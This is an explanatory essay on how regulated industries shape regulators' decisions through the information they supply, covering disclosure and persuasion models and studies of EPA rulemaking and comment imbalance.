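# When the regulated industry supplies the facts for public deliberation

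## Why public decisions depend on facts held by industry

Regulators, expert committees and panels of citizens often judge companies on evidence those companies produced. In November 2020 a committee of outside experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, using a briefing document that FDA staff had written with Biogen, the drug's maker. No member voted to recommend ordinary approval, yet the FDA approved the drug seven months later by a faster route, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce.

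Joint authorship of that kind is rare, but public bodies commonly depend on industry for facts. Drug companies run the trials, oil companies own the wells, and online platforms keep the logs, so a public body that wants to judge any of them needs information they hold. Usually nobody lies or takes a bribe, but the source of the facts can still influence the decision, sometimes a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

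### Why firms hold the facts

To write a sensible rule, a regulator has to know whether there is a problem, what causes it, what firms could do differently, and what would happen if the law made them do it. When Firestone tyres were blowing out on American roads, the highway safety agency had to work out how much of the blame lay with heat, under-inflation, the tyres' design and the vehicles that ran on them. A rule requiring air bags takes even more information, because the agency has to estimate how many lives the bags would save, how many buyers a higher price would keep in older, less safe cars, and how many children the inflating bags would hurt. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) used both examples to argue that regulators need information for nearly everything they do, and that the best source is often the firm they regulate.

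Government scientists can study earthquakes and epidemics as easily as anyone, but a firm knows more about the hazards its own business creates. It tests its products, receives complaints from customers and workers, employs people who have spent years on the process, and owns the plant. IBM, for example, kept databases on the chemicals used in its production, its employees' exposure to them, and those employees' medical histories. Coglianese and colleagues treat it as generally accepted that tobacco companies knew the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms the risks of vinyl chloride, decades before any government could have known. Firms have an even greater advantage in predicting the effects of changes that nobody has made yet. A factory's own engineers can estimate what it would cost to halve an emission and how long the refit would take, while an outside chemist mostly has to guess.

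A regulator that refused all evidence from industry because the source has a stake in the decision would lack facts it needs to set limits. It could set them too loose to prevent the harm or too tight for any plant to meet. When David Kessler was commissioner of the FDA, he had one of the agency's laboratories investigate whether cigarette makers were adding extra nicotine. The chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have carried added nicotine. Neither effort produced anything useful. Kessler soon found much better evidence inside the industry.

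An agency also can't simply order firms to hand over the facts. It may demand information only where Congress has authorised it to, and in the tobacco case the FDA had no general power to issue subpoenas (legal orders for evidence). It also has to know what to ask for, because a firm that complies rarely volunteers anything the demand left out. A firm can also contest a demand through several rounds of administrative and court review. Some of the information doesn't exist, because a firm that suspects a hazard may prefer not to study it, knowing that the findings would bring pressure for expensive changes.

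### Three settings and one chain

In a *consultation*, a government or agency publishes a proposal and invites written comments and evidence for a set period. Anyone may reply, so what the agency receives depends on who has the time and motive to write. American agencies must by law respond to every significant comment, so staff have to spend time on a detailed submission. Agencies also receive a good deal of information before the period opens, in meetings, letters and phone calls.

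An *advisory committee* is a panel of outside experts that hears evidence and votes or advises before an agency decides. Its members work from briefing materials, which they receive before and during the meeting. At the FDA these include summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, reports of adverse reactions, and statistical analyses. FDA officials told staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce that the agency generally wants its own document kept separate from the company's, so members can normally compare two interpretations, though both are of the company's trials.

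A *citizens' panel* is a group of ordinary people who study an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. The organisers usually choose them by lot or as a representative sample. Few of them know the subject beforehand, and nearly everything they learn comes from documents, videos and speakers that the organisers provide. A company can influence the panel by paying for it, by sending a speaker, or by being the only source available to the people writing the briefing.

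These settings differ most in how well people can question the facts industry gives them. Agency staff may spend years on a rule and can return to a firm with questions. Committee members may have only a day, but they are specialists and can tell when a comparison is missing. Members of a citizens' panel mostly have to rely on the organisers to notice such gaps.

In all of these settings a fact travels the same road before it affects anything. Take an invented chemical plant that leaks a solvent:

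1. Somebody measures the leak, or nobody does.
2. The plant's managers select what to report, perhaps the yearly average and not the worst hour.
3. Somebody interprets the figure, by setting it against a baseline or a safety threshold, and calls it low.
4. The figure reaches the agency, early or late, on the first page or the nine-hundredth.
5. Somebody checks it, by measuring again or going back to the plant's records, or nobody does.
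6. The agency uses it in the rule, or leaves it aside.

The plant can affect the outcome at almost every one of these points without saying anything false. Early damage is the hardest to repair, because a good check will catch a misleading average but can't recover a measurement that nobody took.

### Regulatory capture

When a regulator ends up serving an industry, it is usually said to have been captured. The economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of capture in 1971, though without using the phrase "regulatory capture". He claimed that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, and governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese explain the mechanism in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A few firms have a great deal at stake in a rule and can organise to influence it, while each voter has little at stake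 and little reason to learn about it. The firms offer politicians campaign money, jobs for party members and help in turning out the vote. In return they get subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on rival products, or fixed prices.

"As a rule" is too strong. Part of Stigler's evidence was that American states with short railway hauls, where trucks competed most with trains, set tighter weight limits on trucks, which he attributed to the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long hauls may have fewer people, and heavy trucks do less harm on emptier roads. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, offered counterexamples in an essay for ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). One was the 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. Car companies fought it hard,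 and it was projected to cost more than $600 million a year.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, replaced the sweeping claim with a definition that somebody could test. Regulatory capture, for them, is regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently steers away from the public interest and towards its own. A person who alleges it should:

- state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
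- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or that it benefited from a rule, doesn't prove capture, since an industry can gain from a rule by accident or because the rule is good for everyone. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing both the policy and the agency.

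This standard is hard to meet, perhaps too hard for everyday use. The editors' best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that decided which American airlines could fly which routes, and they concede in a footnote that proof is hard to find even in that case. Philip Wallach, reviewing the book, took this as an admission that probably no single case meets the standard without controversy.

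The legal scholar Sidney Shapiro would require less evidence of capture. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012), he would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, and would leave the agency or the firms to rebut the presumption. He reasons that most protective statutes in the United States tell agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, and that regulated firms can generally be expected to want less protection than that. His presumption seems a reasonable way to decide which agencies to investigate, but it is a poor way to conclude that an agency has been captured, because the policies industry favours are sometimes right.

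### Capture through information

In Stigler's account, politicians trade favours. Shapiro starts from the evidence that many officials also want to protect the public, and argues that they can still be captured through what they read and hear. This is called information capture. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, applied the term to agencies swamped by information. More broadly, it means gaining control over a decision through the supply of information, whether by its volume, selection, framing, timing or absence.

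Industry influences officials mostly through repetition. Firms can afford to submit detailed criticism in every proceeding, while environmental groups take part occasionally and the unorganised public hardly ever does, so most of the figures officials see come from one side. James Landis, reporting to President-elect Kennedy in 1960, wrote of a "daily machine-gun-like impact" on an agency and its staff. Shapiro connects this with the availability heuristic, the well-documented tendency to judge how likely something is by the information that comes to mind most easily. Someone who has heard forty accounts of what a rule would cost, and two of the injuries it would prevent, will tend to overrate the cost. After a few years, they may struggle to imagine any policy the industry hasn't already described. Howard Latin, another legal scholar, used the term negative feedback for the way constant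 criticism from one side moves even sincere officials towards that side.

Sunstein's essay in the ProMarket collection describes a related problem, "epistemic capture", in which regulators' beliefs are incomplete or false even though nobody has threatened them or promised them anything.

Agrell and Gautier (2017), in *A Theory of Soft Capture*, reach a similar result without assuming any error of judgement. In their economic model, a politician asks a regulator to report a firm's type (whether its costs are high or low, for example), which only the firm knows. The regulator can pay to produce an estimate or pass along a free but less accurate one from the firm. In equilibrium, it passes along the firm's estimate to save the expense, and the firm earns more from knowing what others don't. The regulator and the firm both gain, so the arrangement sustains itself without any exchange of favours.

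None of this requires a bribe, a campaign donation or the prospect of a job in the industry. Shapiro deals with political money and job offers separately, along with budget cuts and the appointment of administrators hostile to their own agency's mission. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A ban on gifts, or a waiting period before an official may join a regulated firm, does not help an official who has sincerely believed a one-sided file. In practice the routes overlap, since an agency that has lost its research budget relies more on what firms send it.

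Information capture and regulatory capture also do not always coincide. A firm's facts may decide a matter and leave the public no worse off, because the facts were right. Coglianese and colleagues go further and argue that closeness to a single firm can serve the public if the firm discloses information that improves the rule. A firm can also mislead a regulator unintentionally because it believes its own false claims. That would not meet the intent requirement in Carpenter and Moss's test, though the resulting rule could be just as bad.

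### What would count as evidence

To show information capture, one must show that the agency would have decided differently if the facts had come from another source. Whether that decision would have been better needs a separate argument. Even the first claim is hard to establish, because the agency makes a given decision only once and usually nobody has collected an independent set of facts, which is why the agency depended on the firm.

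Shapiro reports a study by Wendy Wagner and two co-authors that counted the comments and changes on thirty-nine US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on hazardous air pollutants. On average, businesses filed 81 percent of the comments on a rule. The agency made changes on about half of the significant issues between the proposed and final versions, and 83 percent of those changes weakened the rule. Rules that drew more industry comments tended to be weakened more. Information capture would produce this pattern, but so would the EPA proposing rules that were too strict and correcting them after hearing some good objections, if the most flawed rules drew the most comments.

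Other studies found no such influence, even where business dominated the process. Shapiro suggests some reasons: state and local governments also file comments and may speak for the public, some firms want stricter rules than their competitors do, and agencies differ in how much they can find out for themselves. Industry may also exert its influence before the comment period. For the same thirty-nine rules, industry averaged eighty-four informal contacts with the EPA before the agency published its proposal, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Anything those contacts achieved was already in the proposal, so comparing the proposal with the final rule would miss it.

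Asking the officials may not help much. Carpenter and Moss observe that regulators who have come to think like the firms they deal with may not be fully aware of it.

Better evidence comes from cases where someone got a second set of facts. Researchers have sometimes obtained a company's raw data and redone the calculation, courts have forced companies to release internal documents, and an experimenter can give similar groups different briefings and compare their conclusions. A recalculation shows only that the decision-makers could have had different facts. Whether they would have decided differently depends on how much they trusted the source. A regulator who already discounts what a company sends may be misled less by a slanted file than one who trusts it.

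## When a decision-maker can learn the truth from an interested source

Under the right conditions, a regulator who distrusts a company enough can learn everything the company knows. Economists showed this in the early 1980s with models of a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

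### Why a firm might reveal bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with apples. A seller with no competitors offers closed boxes that could hold anything from no apples to 100. He can't lie about the number, but he can leave the label blank or write something true but vague, such as "at least three". The buyers know he has counted. If the label is blank, a buyer should conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same logic, a buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well write the true number.

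Smith's slides for Stanford students, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show the process in stages. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 show theirs to employers. The rest average 2.9, so employers assume that anyone who hides their grades has a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the students still hiding theirs average only 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until nobody gains by hiding.

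Milgrom described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism," meaning that the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. This skepticism works even without a rival seller or an independent laboratory, and if lying is already illegal, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The regulator can check every claim at no cost, so the firm can leave things out but can't lie.
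- The firm has the facts, and the regulator knows that it has them.
- Reporting costs the firm nothing, and the regulator can take in everything it reports.
- The regulator knows which decision the firm wants, and draws the worst conclusion from any gap.
- The regulator is free to act on that conclusion.

Reporting usually has a cost, if only because competitors read the report too. Smith works through a model in which this cost is fixed. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and reporting costs the firm 0.1 on the same scale. If every firm below 0.2 stays quiet, the regulator will rate a quiet firm at their average, 0.1. A firm at 0.15 would net only 0.05 by reporting, so it stays quiet. A firm at 0.3 would net 0.2, so it reports. The cut-off is 0.2, twice the cost of reporting.

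Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only part of the evidence. Similarly, if a firm has twenty studies and the regulator has time for three, the firm will show the three most favorable. Tobacco companies have selected studies in much this way. A sensible regulator will assume that the other seventeen are no more favorable than any of the three it saw, but it won't know how unfavorable they are.

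Some facts are also too expensive to prove. The best doctor for treating ulcers may have no affordable way to prove it to a patient. Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. A seller who promises to pay if a car breaks down doesn't have to explain its engineering, and buyers will suspect one who offers less than full cover. A warranty only works for failures that everyone can observe and trace to the product, which usually rules out a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure.

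### When the firm may have nothing to report

A chemical company can often plead ignorance, whereas Grossman's seller can't because everyone knows he has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers hold back some information whose release wouldn't hurt the business, such as earnings forecasts, because outsiders can't tell whether they have it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed the mathematics. Silence may mean that the firm knows nothing or that it knows something bad, and this doubt lets firms withhold part of what they know.

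In one example, the quality of a firm's product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With probability p, the firm has a test result that shows the exact quality. It can prove a result it has but can't prove that it has none. The firm wants the regulator to rate the product as highly as possible.

Suppose that p is 0.5, and that the regulator at first takes silence to mean that the firm ran no test. It would rate a silent firm's product at the average, 0.5, so every firm with a result below 0.5 would keep quiet. A regulator who sees this coming lowers its rating to about 0.417, because some of the silent firms are hiding poor results. A firm with a result of 0.45 now does better by reporting it. As such firms come forward the rating slips a little further, and it settles at about 0.414. In general, the firm hides every result below a threshold x, where

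x = [(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

The bottom of the fraction is the chance that the regulator hears nothing, either because the firm has no result (1 − p) or because it has one below x (p·x). The top weights each group by its average quality, which is 1/2 for untested products and x/2 for hidden results. The equation simplifies to x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), which gives these values:

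| Chance that the firm has a result (p) | Results it hides | Chance that the regulator hears nothing | Share of silences that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The regulator's rating of silent firms is right on average but wrong for most individual firms. At p = 0.5, a product that its maker knows to be worth 0.05 gets a rating of 0.41. Untested products also get 0.41, although they average 0.5, so firms with nothing to report are underrated because others are hiding what they know.

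The share of firms that have results can decide whether a product is approved. Suppose the regulator approves any product it expects to score at least 0.4. If half of all firms have results, it will approve the product of every firm that reports nothing, including the firm whose result was 0.05. If nine in ten have results, it will reject the products of firms that report nothing.

That is the argument for making tests compulsory and registering them publicly. Requiring tests raises p and leaves firms less room to claim ignorance. A register works more directly, because an agency that can see a trial began last year can ask for the result and treat a refusal the way Grossman's buyers treat a blank label. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) supports this with a related model, in which the threshold for hiding falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether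 a firm has information. But the gain comes slowly, and even at p = 0.99 a firm can hide the worst 9 percent of results, which are probably the ones a regulator most needs to see.

The law can also penalise firms for withholding bad news. Marinovic and Varas modelled this in *No news is good news* and found that the risk of lawsuits also leads firms to volunteer less good news, because investors have less reason to be suspicious of silence. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

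Real managers are more forthcoming than these models predict. Smith notes that they often announce bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits, whereas the basic models assume they care only about the current share price. A firm that expects to deal with the same agency for decades has similar reasons to be candid, though those reasons may not be enough if the bad news would end sales of its main product.

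### Choosing the test

A firm that reports every result honestly still has a good deal of power if it designs the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but decides what to investigate. The numbers in that example apply equally well to a firm testing its product.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 products are safe and 70 are unsafe, and that neither the firm nor the regulator knows which are which. The regulator approves a product if it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. With no test it approves nothing, and with a perfect test it approves 30. The firm can do better with a test that passes every safe product and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones:

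1. All 30 safe products pass.
2. So do 30 of the 70 unsafe products, while the other 40 fail.
3. A product that passes is therefore safe in 30 cases out of 60, which is just enough for approval.

The regulator approves 60 products out of 100, although it knows that 70 are unsafe, knows exactly how the test works and sees every result. Each approval is reasonable given the evidence, but the test has not made the regulator's decisions more accurate. Without the test, the regulator would have refused all 100 products and been wrong about the 30 safe ones, whereas now it is wrong about the 30 unsafe ones it approved.

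A test like this can look fair. Every safe drug will pass a six-week trial, but so will many drugs whose harm takes six months to appear. AI developers could choose similarly lenient safety tests for their own models.

Registering the test doesn't solve this problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medical trial registers, and the rule that companies submit trial designs to the FDA in advance, as settings that fit their model especially well. Because the company can't change the design or hide the result afterwards, the regulator can believe the reported result, and a weak test becomes more persuasive. But an agency that sees the design early has a chance to object to it.

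A stricter standard helps. If the regulator in the example demanded 90 percent confidence, the firm's best test would let through only about 3 of the 70 unsafe products. But the standard would be hard to keep, because the regulator would have to refuse a product that looked 80 percent likely to be safe, which it would rather approve once the results were in. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a decision-maker who could commit to refusing anything short of certainty would get a test that fully revealed the truth. Real trials never offer certainty, so a regulator can get only part of this benefit. Even a little independent evidence also helps, because the firm's ideal test leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and refusing.

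The firm's advantage in this example depends on the decision being yes or no. It can disappear when the policy, such as an emission limit, can take any value on a scale. Kamenica and Gentzkow modelled a lobby that funds a study to influence a well-meaning politician. The lobby's ideal policy is a weighted average of the best policy for society and a fixed extreme. If the best policy for society has more than half the weight, the lobby should fund a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, the lobby should fund no study. A slanted study never beats the better of these two options. This result is hard to reconcile with the observation that industry-funded studies often favour industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience for such studies may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that real interests differ from those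 in their simple example.

### Choosing not to test

The maker of a product already on sale may do best not to test it. The firm in the approval example gained from testing only because the regulator would otherwise have refused approval. If 70 of the 100 products were safe, the regulator would approve all of them without evidence, and testing could only reduce the number approved.

Wagner (2004) argued in *Commons Ignorance* that American environmental law puts many firms in roughly this position. She imagines a common pasture whose managers don't know whether it holds 12 cows or 120. The cattle owners have the best information but won't share it, and they insist that the cows are fertilising the grass. As she described the law, makers of pesticides and some other hazardous products had to test them, and polluters above certain thresholds had to report what they released. Outside such categories,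 firms mostly had no duty to study how their activities affected health or the environment.

The EPA needed information about harm before it could regulate, so a firm that studied the question and found a hazard helped the agency justify regulating it. The findings could also benefit other firms that hadn't paid for them. Wagner found that when the stakes are high, firms avoid producing such information and also spend money to discredit public research that suggests harm.

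The law limits how a regulator can act on its suspicions. Grossman's buyer can assume the worst and walk away, but an agency that has to show harm first can't restrict a chemical merely because its maker has kept quiet. A drug company has to produce evidence before it may sell a new drug, so silence keeps the drug off the market and the company has a strong reason to run trials. It may still prefer a lenient trial, but it can't sell the drug without one. Whether unravelling can begin therefore depends partly on who bears the burden of proof.

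Wagner proposed penalties for concealing health and safety information and for improperly stirring up controversy about public research. She also wanted standard information requirements, incentives to produce information, and subsidies for government research. The penalties for concealment would probably work badly alone, since a company that expected punishment for hiding a bad result might reasonably decide not to test at all.

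### Getting firms to break ranks

Sometimes several firms already know about a hazard, and the regulator needs only one of them to talk. Coglianese and colleagues analyse this as a game in which every firm in the industry has to keep silent. If one asbestos maker tells an agency what it knows, it exposes all the others, and nobody can take the information back. When every firm loses by disclosure, each can see that the others will keep quiet, so they all stay silent without any agreement.

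Firms are less likely to all stay silent about a harm when a rule would hurt some of them less than others. Suppose a rule would require a filter for fumes that costs a modern plant $1 million and its older competitor $10 million. The modern plant might win enough of its competitor's customers to more than cover the cost, which would give it a reason to tell the agency about the fumes.

Coglianese and colleagues argue that a regulator's basic strategy should be to find such differences in interest, exploit them and, if necessary, create them. The regulator usually can't pay for information openly, but it can look for a firm that will answer follow-up questions and explain the background, which firms rarely do in reply to a formal demand. Hostile questioning tends to produce narrower answers.

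The regulator also has to consider how the rest of the industry might retaliate against a firm that talks. Partly for this reason, Coglianese and colleagues defend some confidentiality in dealings between officials and firms, though they accept that it conflicts with the openness that administrative law otherwise promotes. Confidentiality could do serious harm, because it also keeps out people who could correct the informant, and the modern plant has a strong incentive to exaggerate how dangerous the fumes are or how well its own filter works. Industry also already has plenty of private contact with officials, judging by the EPA's air pollution rules. The case for confidentiality seems strongest when the agency can later check what the informant said against documents or measurements.

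### When rival suppliers of facts help

A more open way to use conflicting interests is to hear both sides, as courts do. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It found that a decision-maker who knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants may not need competition. Suspicion alone can bring out the information, as it does for the apple buyers. A decision-maker without that knowledge can't generally rely on competition to make up for it.

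A decision-maker is more likely to learn the truth when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition can then reduce how much the decision-maker has to know beforehand or work out about the parties' motives. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, the condition for full revelation in this kind of model is that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it turns out to be. Two drug companies with competing products may well meet this condition for most facts about either drug, since each wants to publicise the side effects of the other's product.

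Two competing drug companies may both stay silent about a side effect caused by an ingredient their drugs share, because neither wants the regulator to hear of it. Adding a third company that uses the same ingredient won't help. Cigarette makers competed fiercely for smokers, but none of them stood to gain from proof that smoking kills. How much a regulator learns therefore depends less on how many firms submit evidence than on whether any of them would benefit from revealing the missing fact.

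A party that wants the truth known can reveal it only if it has the evidence. In the earlier example with hidden test results, suppose there is also a residents' group that wants the product rated as low as possible and may obtain the same result independently of the firm. If the group has a nine in ten chance of getting the result, a bad result that the firm is hiding stays hidden only one time in ten. If the group can afford few tests and has a one in ten chance, the bad result stays hidden nine times in ten. The two sides are equally opposed in both cases, and the hearing may look equally balanced because each side has a speaker.

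According to Vaccari (2023), a decision-maker can always make the right choice by relying on two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests if misreporting is prohibitively costly. The choice is harder when either adviser can distort the facts at a reasonable cost, because the regulator may then face two contradictory accounts with no cheap way to tell which is false. A poorer group is also at a disadvantage because it may be unable to pay for the work that would expose a misleading analysis. It would need money for its own measurements or a right to see the firm's data, and more time to speak would do little to help.

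## How volume and complexity shut out other participants

A group with little money can also lose because it can't keep up with the reading. In the early 1990s the EPA wrote a rule on toxic emissions from chemical plants. The proposal ran to more than 187 pages. Twenty-two companies and trade associations commented on the section about leaks from storage tanks, as did two public-interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. In the final version, which filled 223 pages, the EPA discussed more than a hundred disputed issues.

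The tank section was lenient. A company employee had to look at the seal on each tank once a year. If there was a leak, the company had 45 days to fix it and could give itself two 30-day extensions. The inspection records stayed at the plant. Wagner, who went through the EPA's files, found no explanation for these terms and no sign that anyone had objected to them. She guesses that the public-interest groups and states had too many other points to fight, or that the EPA gave way on tanks to win industry's agreement on other issues. The EPA may also have thought a yearly inspection was enough.

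### How the law rewards excess

Wagner blames such results on "filter failure", a phrase she takes from the writer Clay Shirky. She means that nothing in the process makes people limit their submissions to what the reader needs.

The duty to answer every significant comment comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how American agencies make rules, which requires agencies to consider what people submit. A court may throw out a rule if the agency neglects this duty. In 1977 an appeals court rejected an FDA rule on whitefish partly because the agency had not answered an important technical comment.

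Courts generally hear an objection only if somebody raised it during the comment period, and they give little weight to vague ones. A company that might sue therefore files every objection it can think of, in detail and with supporting documents. The company pays for writing its comments but not for the time the agency spends reading them, and the law doesn't limit their number or length. Appeals courts protect themselves much better from long filings, by restricting the pages, margins and even font size of the briefs they receive.

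The agency has its own reasons to write too much. The Act requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but Wagner found no case in which a court rejected a rule because the statement was too long or too hard to follow. Courts have, however, rejected rules because the agency explained too little. Most judges defer to the EPA on technical matters, but the agency can't predict whether it will get a panel that examines every contested point. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw compared the courts to "robed roulette wheels". The agency therefore prepares its explanation for the strictest panel.

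If an agency changes a proposal too much after the comment period, it may have to hold another comment period, so it tries to settle the difficult points before publishing the proposal. It usually does this with help from the companies that know the most and are most likely to sue. Wagner wrote in 2010 that the law generally didn't require agencies to record these early conversations. One corporate official recalled leading a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really started work.

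All of this can happen without anyone intending to overwhelm the agency, though some firms do intend it. Wagner cites Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, who described the tactics more than thirty years earlier. They wrote that a firm that can't legally withhold a damaging fact does best to bury it "in a mountain of irrelevant material".

### Staff, public-interest groups and judges

One EPA rule drew 481 commenters. According to a staff member, processing the comments took 1,600 hours of EPA staff time in a single week, equivalent to forty people working full time. Agencies often hire contractors to summarise comments and draft replies, which can leave the contractors making choices that belong to the agency. Staff also spend their time on whatever someone might litigate, which leaves less time for designing a better rule. Officials who dislike what industry wants face the same pressure.

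Public-interest groups have to do more work than companies to take part in rulemaking, and they get less in return. An environmental group has a stake in nearly every EPA rule, whereas a boat builder has a stake in only a few and already knows how its own plant works. The more technical a rule becomes, the harder it is to interest donors or newspapers in it. Few people will donate because a group won a shorter inspection interval for tank seals. Some groups never take part, and others give up midway. A group that files no comment usually can't sue later, so the agency has less reason to worry about what it thinks.

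Judges are supposed to correct an agency that has listened to only one side, but they have to work from the same record the agency used. In 1979 a federal appeals court described a record of more than ten thousand pages as "a sump in which the parties have deposited a sundry mass of materials". The political scientist R. Shep Melnick suspects that some judges defer to agencies out of exhaustion. Judges also see only the disputes that somebody brings, so if only companies sue, no court will consider whether the rule is too weak.

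The legal scholar Steven Croley is more hopeful. He argues that open procedures protect agencies from information capture because many different interests can supply facts and question each other's. Wagner accepts that this happens with prominent rules, but her argument is about obscure ones. Croley's main case studies were of rules that public-interest groups had prompted, so they provide little evidence about the obscure rules Wagner describes.

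### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters tested part of this argument on ninety EPA rules, each limiting toxic emissions from one type of industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. (Shapiro cited this study, though he gives the number of rules as thirty-nine.) Law students coded the EPA's logs of its contacts with outsiders and its published explanations of what it had changed after the comment period and why.

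| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

For each rule, the EPA's formal requests for information produced another eighty-six exchanges with companies. State regulators averaged nine contacts before the proposal, and some argued for stricter limits, so public-interest groups had a little more support than the table shows.

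Commenters raised an average of twenty-two significant issues per rule. The EPA made changes on about thirteen of them, mostly to weaken the rule. It turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Public-interest groups did strongly influence when the EPA issued the rules. It issued 73 percent of them under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues attribute these deadlines to the groups' lawsuits. Such suits are cheap and nearly always succeed. They probably got limits in place sooner, but a hurried agency may also rely more on industry for its facts.

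The imbalance in access is hard to dispute, even though the EPA's logs of early contacts were incomplete. The evidence on influence is much weaker. The EPA generally didn't name the commenters behind a change, so the study assumed that industry had asked for any change that weakened a rule and public-interest groups for any that strengthened it. The coders often disagreed, especially about changes that favoured public-interest groups, where their reliability score was 0.36 (the study treats scores well below 0.75 as weak). The study also counted a minor adjustment the same as an exemption for a whole class of plants.

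The correlation between industry comments and weakening changes was 0.56. But weakening changes were also more common when there were more public-interest comments, which are unlikely to have caused them. Wagner and colleagues plausibly attribute this to both sides commenting more on the same rules. But that suggests something about the rules themselves, such as their scope or their faults, may also explain part of the correlation with industry comments.

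The EPA might also have made its proposals stricter than it wanted, expecting industry to bargain them down. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because courts judge each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry. They also point out that six of the rules went to a final court judgment, and environmental groups won five of those cases. This is good evidence that some of the rules were weaker than the law required. It is less informative about the other eighty-four, since the groups presumably picked cases they expected to win.

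The study also doesn't show that complexity kept the public-interest groups away. All ninety rules were highly technical, so there were no simple ones to compare them with. Lack of money or publicity could also have kept the groups away, and major newspapers covered only twelve of the rules.

### Putting industry's influence to use

If agencies responded by keeping industry at a distance, they would lose information that nobody else has. The legal scholar Laurence Tai argued in *Harnessing Industry Influence* (2016) that a regulator, or Congress, should instead start from a position that industry dislikes and then give industry generous access to argue against it.

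Suppose a regulator believes that the safe limit for a fume is between 2 and 10 units. A company whose tests point to 6 will keep quiet if the regulator proposes 10, but has a good reason to hand over the tests if it proposes 2. Contract lawyers would call the lower proposal a penalty default, a fallback rule so unwelcome to the party with the information that it prefers to disclose it. The EPA already does something similar with power plants. When a plant's emissions monitor breaks down, the agency assumes that emissions were nearly as high as they could have been until the monitor is fixed, so the owner gains nothing from leaving it broken.

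Wagner (2016), in *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, agreed that regulation should draw out more information but doubted that this approach would reliably do so. Her first worry was the work of checking what industry submits, much of which is neither fraudulent nor trustworthy. She cites a study of twelve regulations in which initial estimates of compliance costs were at least double the actual costs in eleven cases. For a 1974 workplace limit on vinyl chloride, the forecasts exceeded $1 billion, and the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

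A company facing a harsh proposal may also have better options than sharing its data. It can lobby Congress or the president, or challenge the rule on legal grounds unrelated to the facts. It may keep even helpful evidence to itself, because a study showing that a chemical is only mildly harmful could persuade a regulator to relax a limit but could also help an injured customer win a lawsuit. And sometimes the evidence doesn't exist and can't be produced, so the harsh proposal becomes the rule.

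Wagner also objected to industry's generous access, because even a proposal that starts out biased against industry can end up favouring it if nobody else takes part. She doubted, too, that the EPA is short of material from industry. Tai had pointed to a 2014 financial rule that began from an anti-industry position and ended with a longer official explanation, full of references to industry's comments. Wagner did not think the extra length proved that the rule was better informed.

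Wagner set out when the approach should work. Industry must have useful information, or be able to produce it, and must be unlikely to share it otherwise. Disclosing it must be industry's best way of fighting the rule, and the agency must have a cheap way of checking what it gets. She thought enforcement might be a more promising place to try the approach than rulemaking.

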